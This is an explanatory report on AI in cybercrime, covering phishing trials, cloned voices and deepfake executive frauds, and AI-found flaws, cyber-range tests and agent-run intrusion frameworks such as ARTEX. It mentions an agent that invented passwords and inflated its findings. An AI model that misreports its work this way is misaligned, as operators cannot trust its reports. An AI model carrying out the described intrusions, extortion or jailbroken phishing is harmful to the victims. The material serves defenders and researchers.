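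With AI, researching a target and writing the email take very little work, and AI can also imitate a voice. Criminals still need people to open bank accounts under false names, move the money between them and turn it into cash or cryptocurrency. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, found a similar division of labour in romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend people online and talk them into fake investments. They interviewed 145 insiders and mapped one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff. Of these, 87% found victims and chatted with them, work that a language model could largely do. The other 13% managed the operation, got victims to pay and laundered the proceeds.

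State-backed groups have also automated much of the early work of their attacks. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI workflows registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims. The human operator stepped in mainly to improve the workflows.

### Trials of AI-written emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) set the early benchmark for spear phishing, or phishing tailored to its target, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, told them to expect marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups.

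| Group | Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam, edited to get past filters | 12% |
| Human experts | One invitation to join research projects, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | AI researched each person and wrote a personal email | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with a person correcting mistakes | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, a single click changes the rate by about four percentage points, so the top three results are effectively equal. The experts wrote one email for everybody, so the trial didn't compare AI-personalized emails with emails personalized by hand. Researching and writing a personalized email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI did it for about four cents. The AI's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the targets. The journal paper *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*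 (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, June 2026) reports the same click rates, so these are still results for 2024 models.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates in a much larger trial, which tested 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. The researchers' software searched the web for each email address and used small, freely available models to write a personal message, at a cost of about $0.03. For comparison, a senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails.

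| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives the first rate as 10.0% because it divides by emails sent, and it concludes that tailoring almost triples the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the researchers' institute, puts the increase at 2.4 times. Both estimates of the increase are probably too high, because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information online, who clicked less often. Among people with public information online, about 6% clicked on a generic email, so tailoring raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8.

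The AI's tailored emails worked less well on people with the longest online profiles, who clicked on 6.3% of them, compared with over 12% for everyone else. This was apparently because the models lost specific details when they had a lot of text to summarise. Stronger models would probably do better. The university had warned its staff to expect a test, which may have reduced all the rates. Its commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

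In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 (11%) clicked. The trial shows that these emails can fool older people, but it included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI-written emails are more effective.

### From a click to a profit

None of these trials measured financial losses. After clicking, a victim usually still has to enter a password or approve a payment, and the criminal has to get the money out. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

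Heiding's team estimated what a click is worth. The expected profit from one email is

profit = *pqm* − *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a click, *q* the chance that a click leads to a payment, *m* the average payment and *c* the cost of the email. They took *m* as $136, from industry estimates. They had no good figure for *q*, so they borrowed 2.35% from marketing, where it is a typical rate for turning clicks into sales. With *p* at 54%, each email brings in

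0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.73.

A handmade phishing email takes a fraudster 34 minutes. At $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage in the team's model, each email costs $3.11, including a cent for the web domain, and loses an average of $1.38. An AI-generated email has the same success rate but costs only $0.05, so it makes an average profit of $1.68.

The result depends heavily on *q*. At 7.9%, the highest rate the team considered, even handmade emails make $2.69 each. At 0.6%, the lowest, AI emails still make $0.39 each. The team valued the time spent building the tool at $16,120, which the fraudster would recover after about 9,600 emails at the middle rate. AI coding agents have probably reduced that cost since. The profit estimates are too high because they leave out the work of turning clicks into money.

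Reducing the time needed to tailor a message matters most for small frauds. A criminal hoping to steal $480,000 from Wexcombe already has good reason to spend 34 minutes on research. For a fraud of that size, AI mainly contributes a convincing voice or face and the ability to try many more companies.

### Cloned voices and live conversation

Listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time.

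*VIPBench* (2026) reports a less alarming result. When listeners compared a real recording with a clone of the same speaker, they said the voices belonged to different people 41% of the time. The published totals imply that they also said this about 19% of the time when both recordings were real and from the same speaker, assuming every pair had the same number of listeners. An employee who rejected every call in which the boss sounded slightly wrong would therefore reject genuine calls fairly often.

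Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played short scam calls to 22 people, who correctly judged whether the speaker was a human or an AI only 37.5% of the time. They misjudged most of the AI clips and most of the human ones, often with confidence. The sample was small, and the AI voices weren't clones of specific people. In all three tests, people were listening for fakes, unlike a busy employee taking a call.

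A live fraud also needs a person or an AI to answer the target's questions. Gressel's team had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI. The AI got 46% of them to comply with a request, compared with 18% for the human. The difference is large, but it amounts to about ten people against four. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a system that holds whole phone conversations by itself. According to Bhatti and colleagues, it obtained sensitive information at substantial rates. However, the researchers had given participants made-up information to protect, and people may guard their own more carefully.

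### Arup and the fake lawyers

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email purportedly from the firm's chief financial officer about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but joined a video call with people who looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake, and that the fraudsters had probably prepared the video in advance from public recordings. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and said its internal systems had not been compromised.

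In November 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with stealing about $129 million in a larger scheme. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that the group allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The group allegedly emailed accounting departments in the chief executive's name, then arranged a phone or video call and used AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive then referred the employee to a fake lawyer, who gave payment instructions.

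People still did much of the work. According to prosecutors, one defendant usually played the lawyer himself, using a handwritten script. The group allegedly moved the money through bank accounts around the world and converted it into cryptocurrency. One suspect boasted of laundering $400 million, according to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026). *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) reports losses including about $11.5 million from a British technology company and $5.2 million from a pet food company in Florida. No court has convicted any of the three on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny the charges.

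Scammers also used a fake lawyer against Fideuram, a private bank owned by Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*, reports that Fideuram lost nearly €100 million because its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer.

### Employees under false identities

According to the US Justice Department, North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to get remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities, and their wages help pay for its weapons programmes. An accomplice in the United States typically receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, often alongside many others in a "laptop farm". The worker controls the laptop from abroad, so the employer sees a connection from the United States.

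AI helps these workers get hired and keep their jobs. SecurityWeek reports that 14 North Koreans charged in December 2024 had used AI-generated credentials in a scheme that made at least $88 million over six years. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in 2026 the security company Nisos infiltrated a group that used AI during job interviews. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some operatives seemed unable to write code or professional English without Claude, and used it for their daily work.

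At least one group of North Korean IT workers still relies on a person rather than AI for video calls. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) follows a new recruit who had no technical skills and was chosen for her spoken English. Within days of her arrival, the group had booked her to meet a client's chief executive, while other members did the technical work.

The employer may lose sensitive information as well as wages. The Justice Department alleges that such workers gained access to source code and to export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor. The scheme depends on accomplices, which gives police a way to disrupt it. In October 2026, US authorities charged 14 people, made two arrests and seized 187 devices, according to *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (Reddy, 2026).

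### Call-backs and second approvals

The best defence against a cloned voice is to hang up and call the person on a number the company already has. If Wexcombe's manager did this, the real chief executive would answer, however convincing the clone was. The evidence for call-backs comes from individual cases rather than controlled trials. Arup's employee uncovered the fraud by contacting head office, but only after making 15 transfers.

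A call-back fails if the fraudster supplies the number. In the $129 million scheme, employees who wanted reassurance could speak to the lawyer, but only through contact details the fake executive had provided. Heaton, whose company sells technology advice, argues that the lawyer was there to stop anyone from checking. Wexcombe's rule should therefore cover everyone involved in an unusual payment, and any request for secrecy should prompt a call.

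Two-person approval forces a fraudster to deceive two employees, but only if the second person checks the request independently. If the manager tells a colleague that the chief executive has just confirmed the payment by phone, the colleague may approve it because of the same fake call. The approvals must also come from two different people. In October's LiteLLM attack, one intruder acted as both engineers. The Fideuram case suggests that senior staff need to follow the rule too. There is little direct evidence of how many frauds second approvals prevent, because companies seldom disclose the ones they stop.

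### Sign-in and training

Phishing-resistant sign-in protects accounts with a passkey or physical security key, which holds a secret that works only with the genuine website's address, so a fake page can't collect anything useful. In a 2019 Google study, security keys blocked every targeted attack, while codes sent by text message blocked 76%.

Attackers can get around passkeys. GTG-20006 mainly used device code phishing, in which an attacker starts signing in on their own device and persuades the victim to approve it on the real sign-in page. A passkey doesn't prevent this because the page is genuine, but a company can turn off device code sign-in for staff who don't need it. Passkeys also don't stop an employee from signing in properly and sending money to a fraudster.

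The evidence for staff training is mixed. At the German university, 4.1% of staff clicked on a generic email modelled on earlier training messages, down from between 5% and 7% in 2024. Training may explain the drop, but so could staff holidays and unused accounts. The same workforce clicked on AI-tailored emails much more often. Training people to recognise fake voices looks even less promising. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but didn't make them any better at telling those voices from real ones. Wexcombe would probably gain more by having its accounts staff practise the call-back, including when an urgent call really does come from the chief executive.

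## AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws

If Wexcombe's payment software has a flaw that lets outsiders in, intruders can use it without deceiving anyone, however careful the accounts staff are. Attackers and defenders both use language models to look for such flaws. The most valuable kind to an attacker is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched.

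### How a model searches

An AI agent looks for software flaws much as a human researcher does. It reads part of a program and guesses what could go wrong, for example that a function uses the message length supplied by the sender without checking it. It then writes an input that should cause the failure, runs the program on it in a test environment and checks the result. If nothing happens, the agent revises its guess or moves to another part of the code. It can repeat this thousands of times, and many agents can work on one program at once.

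Older tools search more narrowly. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones crash it. A static analyser scans the code without running it and flags known dangerous patterns, such as a customer's text ending up in a database command. Both can miss logic errors, where the program runs normally but its rules are wrong.

Suppose Wexcombe's payment software asks staff for a one-time code after their password. During testing, a programmer added an exception for requests labelled as coming from the office and forgot to remove it. Anyone who can add the label can now skip the code. A fuzzer would find no crash, because the program does exactly what the programmer wrote. A language model might detect that the exception defeats the purpose of the check, because it has learned what such checks are for from a lot of other code. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought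 in May 2026 that leading models were very good at this but still struggled with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

Models also find older kinds of flaws, including the memory errors that fuzzers were built to catch. In these errors, a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. They make up most of the flaws that Anthropic (2026) names on its public disclosure dashboard.

### From a suspicion to an attack

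Before a suspected flaw can lead to an intrusion, someone has to prove that it is real, turn it into an exploit, and use the exploit on a target that may have other defences.

Many suspected flaws fail at the first of these steps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

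A real flaw may also be hard to exploit. In a test by the security company Irregular, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a memory error in a common browser and wrote an exploit that ran its own code there. But the browser's sandbox, which confines whatever a web page runs, was switched off for the test, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

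### A zero-day in criminal hands

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that it believed AI had helped to develop. Well-known criminals were planning a joint attack on many organisations at once. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source program for managing computer systems. The program was vulnerable because its developer had written in a fixed assumption about what to trust, much like the forgotten exception at Wexcombe. The script worked only with a valid username and password, so the criminals would still have had to steal or buy a login for each victim.

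Google had high confidence that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. It based this view on the script, which had long textbook-style comments, detailed help menus, and a severity score that an AI model had apparently made up. Google didn't think the criminals had used its own Gemini models. The comments and the score suggest that a model wrote the exploit, but they are weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code.

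Google told the program's developer about the flaw and worked to disrupt the operation. This may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit, and Google reported no victims.

A less sophisticated attacker did succeed with a new exploit. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties with stolen API keys used Claude to write and debug an exploit for an undocumented weakness in WordPress, the software behind many websites. Anthropic reports that the exploit gave the hacktivist administrator accounts on at least four victims' sites without a valid login. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the hacktivist found the weakness.

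### GTG-10007's dozen possible zero-days

GTG-10007 is Anthropic's label for a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The group set up Claude to look for flaws in network and security appliances, which companies often use to guard their networks, and Claude kept working while the operators were away.

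The workflow unpacked the software inside a device and ran it through a decompiler, which turns machine code back into readable code. Claude made thousands of decompiler requests to trace the connections between functions, and used notes from earlier work and other people's published exploits to form guesses. It then wrote exploit code, tested it on a copy of the product in the group's lab, and revised it until it worked.

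One GTG-10007 workflow produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings" in a month, but Anthropic doesn't say how many were real. Outside security firms have confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic's own flaw-hunting programme. At that rate, about 11 of 12 would be real. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, one of its five findings was real. At that rate, only two or three of 12 would be. Neither rate applies directly to GTG-10007, which used weaker models than Mythos Preview but was probably searching code that fewer people had checked.

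The group also had some firmer results. It used its lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and it built working exploits for several families of appliances. It tried to break into the same kinds of appliance at government organisations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether those attempts worked.

### What Mythos Preview changed

Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview so good at hacking that in April 2026 it released the model only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

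Epoch AI combined about 15 exploit tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Some people had seen little difference between it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For example, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in outside tests. Epoch AI attributes such results to comparisons that used either an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

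The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entering the public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The result from curl supports this doubt, because its developers had already used several AI scanners and the one real flaw Mythos Preview found was minor. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Finding and exploiting flaws are linked skills, because a model that can exploit a flaw has also proved that the flaw is real.

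### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole attack, using simulated company networks called cyber ranges. The first to fall was "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished it in three of ten attempts. A newer version did better, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

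On December 1, 2026, the institute published results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The designers had planted a weak route for the model to find in the earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
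| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this range is probably at least 78%. A model with a lower rate would win all 12 less than 5% of the time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

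The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so members of the public would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits of the test. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended, as if they already had a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside than that they can break into one.

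The absence of a security team may matter a great deal. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but the two were about equally good at staying hidden. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that used real, up-to-date software with no planted flaws, while Sol solved 34. On tasks that involved evading detection, Astra succeeded at 52% and Sol at 51%. In one of the software challenges, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

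### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, which gives them one clear advantage. Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. In July 2025, Google said that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into many phones and browsers. According to Google, attackers already knew about the flaw and were preparing to use it.

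Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is a much larger effort. About 50 partners used Mythos Preview on their own software and found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with help from an older Claude model.

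Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and it publishes running totals. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, quoted the May totals for reports and patches.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
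| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported anything new. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check must be false alarms, and Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But outside firms had confirmed thousands more flaws that Anthropic hadn't yet reported, partly because it lacked the capacity. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

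Companies that fix their own code can patch flaws much faster. Anthropic's customers used another of its tools to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Critics think the programme has achieved less than the large numbers suggest. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, and only two were known to have been used by attackers. VulnCheck also reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

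KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of these figures, finds some of the criticism fair and some based on a misreading. For example, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the dashboard reports 629 patches. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Outsiders can't count these fixes, which may be most of the benefit. The figure of two exploited flaws is also hard to interpret, since it would be low whether the flaws were unimportant or developers had fixed important ones before attackers found them.

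### What attackers gain

An attacker needs only one system that still has the flaw. If Wexcombe has 300 computers and installs a patch on 99% of them, three remain vulnerable.

Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see which lines the developer changed, then working out what was wrong with them. Language models are well suited to this because they can read the change and explain its purpose. In open-source projects, the fix may be public before users can install it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have made in a project's main code but not in the versions people use. Such gaps were once very hard to find but are now very easy to spot.

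Attackers have also begun to automate work on known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse flaws listed in the public catalogue and test exploits for them.

Finding more flaws helps defenders only if they also fix the flaws and install the fixes. Mozilla probably gains, because it controls its browser's code and can send updates straight to users. Wexcombe could scan the payment software it wrote and repair it the same week, but it would have to wait for others to fix everything else it runs. Anthropic warns of new risks while people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

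Restricting the best models gives defenders a head start, but nobody knows how long it will last. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025, such models were six to ten months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, and the AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that the narrowing didn't show whether open models would match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. Even if open models lagged by ten months, maintainers working at their present pace would need far longer than that to clear the backlog.

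## Intrusions run by AI agents, and malware that uses AI

A flaw in Wexcombe's payment software might only get an intruder into one machine. The intruder would still have to explore the network, find more passwords, reach the loan records and copy them, which can take skilled people days. Since 2025, criminals and state-backed groups have given much of this work to AI agents.

### How an attack framework works

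An attack framework uses the same loop as Wexcombe's invoice agent, in which a program runs the tools that a model picks and feeds the results back to the model. Most of its tools are programs that security testers have used for years, such as those that list the machines on a network or try stolen passwords. If a tool fails, the model reads the error message and tries something else.

Long intrusions make this loop expensive, because the model remembers nothing between steps except what the program puts in its input. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of the attack, and the model rereads the whole record every time. Over *n* steps it reads

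1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 500*n*(*n* + 1)

tokens, or about 5 million for 100 steps. If a lead agent instead divides the work among ten helper agents that take ten steps each, every helper reads 55,000 tokens. The total is then 550,000, plus whatever the lead agent reads to keep track of them. The helpers can also work at the same time.

The agents use stored notes to share what they learn. GTG-10007, the Changsha group that searched security appliances for flaws, saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so it could stop a campaign and resume it later. In an attack on Wexcombe, one helper might discover that a former supplier's password still works and save a note about it. The lead agent would read the note and send other helpers to search the machines that the password opens.

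According to Anthropic, people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. In some operations a person directs each intrusion, while in others the agents work for hours or days with little supervision. More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases that Anthropic described in September 2026.

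### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal it calls GTG-2002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, to steal data from organisations and extort money from them. The Japan Times (2025) reports at least 17 victims within about a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen data included medical and financial records, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

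The criminal directed the campaign, while Claude ran commands on the victims' networks. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude used the stolen financial data to work out how much ransom to demand, and that it wrote the ransom notes that appeared on victims' screens. The published amounts are demands and don't show what anyone paid.

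Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and automated 80% to 90% of the intrusion work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

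The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of the agents' share of the hands-on work, not of the decisions. Anthropic thought people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it. If agents run 1,000 commands in an intrusion and a person makes only five decisions, the agents have done nearly all the work when counted by actions, but those five decisions may determine who the victim is and what the attackers steal.

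Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Mass theft of credentials in 2026

In the second quarter of 2026, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to attack others. Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident response company, found that the attacker had combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks into a system that scanned for weaknesses and collected passwords and keys. CyberInsider reports that the attacker built and launched the system in less than six hours and used it to compromise thousands of credentials belonging to other parties.

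The attacker wrote or supplied the playbooks, and the agents then ran the scans and fixed errors without constant direction. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) points out that the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own addresses. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, called the attack a "mass exploitation campaign in just six hours" in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The confirmed harm is credential theft. Some of the credentials may have expired or been duplicates, so thousands of stolen credentials don't necessarily mean thousands of further break-ins.

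Anthropic described a larger theft by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, which it calls GTG-50014. One affiliate broke into a company that sells online software to businesses and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft's sign-in system from more than 40 corporate tenants, which are companies' separate areas within a shared service. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all the work.

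That is about 62 sets an hour. The agents copied the tokens from a store of login sessions, so a single break-in exposed many companies, and the rate doesn't mean that they broke into a new company every 50 minutes. The theft might have been possible without AI, though a person would probably have needed longer to understand an unfamiliar system and write programs to export the data.

Other GTG-50014 attacks did more obvious damage. The operators stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In another attack, they used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

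The human operators often gave the agents only a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let them work until the task was done. The operators didn't always understand the systems they were stealing from. One operator, who called himself "frkoo", used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. He also carelessly exposed the address of one of his own servers and several tokens that controlled his message bots.

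### ARTEX and its users

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but later attackers could download one. One such framework is ARTEX, which a developer known as "Autumn-27" published in July 2026 for security testers with permission to attack the systems they test. It relies on external models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers had been using it since at least August, mostly with DeepSeek's cheaper models.

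The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8 after reports of misuse, but copies and a paid version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some of these probably belonged to legitimate testers, so the figure is a better measure of adoption than of crime. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on October 30, describes ARTEX as one of several similar frameworks that attackers had begun to use for highly automated intrusions.

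The best-documented campaign is by Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used ARTEX with a DeepSeek model and another company's model. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the group's targets included foreign ministries on several continents, American defence and semiconductor organisations, and telephone companies.

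CrowdStrike, a security company, confirmed that the attackers had got inside nine of the 200 or more organisations and continued their work there, for example by installing a backdoor program for later access. The attackers also tried passwords or searched for credentials at 12 or more others. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) cites press comments that about 70% of the targets showed at least moderately convincing evidence of intrusion, which would be around 140 organisations. That figure is much less firm than the nine confirmed intrusions.

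A human operator stayed involved throughout. The group's server sometimes exposed transcripts of the agents' work, and Trent notes that some passages were marked "human instruction" in Chinese. At one pharmaceutical company, the operator told the agents to look for computers without CrowdStrike's security software. The agents ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a historical maximum of about 40 for a person. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. Agents reread their notes at every step, so this total reflects a lot of repetition as well as a lot of work.

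Other attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions, including banks. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) identified servers from the campaign but not the attackers. According to the FBI, the attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In a third case, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup and through them gained access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants.

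The FBI found that ARTEX is good at locating neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old staff applications. Wexcombe might protect its payment software well and still lose data through a forgotten portal for mortgage brokers. ARTEX also produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which should help defenders. But some intrusions went from first targeting to high-level access in under three hours, so defenders who didn't read an alert until the next morning would have been too late.

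Defences still stopped some of the agents' actions. In one intrusion, the agents tried several ways to reach the servers that control a company's user accounts, but security software on the machines blocked those attempts.

### The first attack that Google calls fully automated

Google's assessment of these attacks changed quickly. In February, Google (2026) described attackers who used AI mainly to save time on research, deception and writing malware. In September, it had still seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. A China-linked group had only attempted to build an automated framework with Gemini. On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group said such activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

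*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the hackers targeted French media, entertainment and education websites with a system that Google's researchers named "exploit_agent". Its agents continuously check widely used software for patches, work out which flaw each patch fixes, write an exploit and run it against targets. No person has to read the code or start the attack.

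Google believes this is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end, although people built the system and supplied it with API keys. A settings file contained a note in Russian reminding the user where to enter the keys. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google places current attacks at its "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both descriptions can be true if a person sets up the system and uses what it steals, but "fully automated" then describes only the steps in between.

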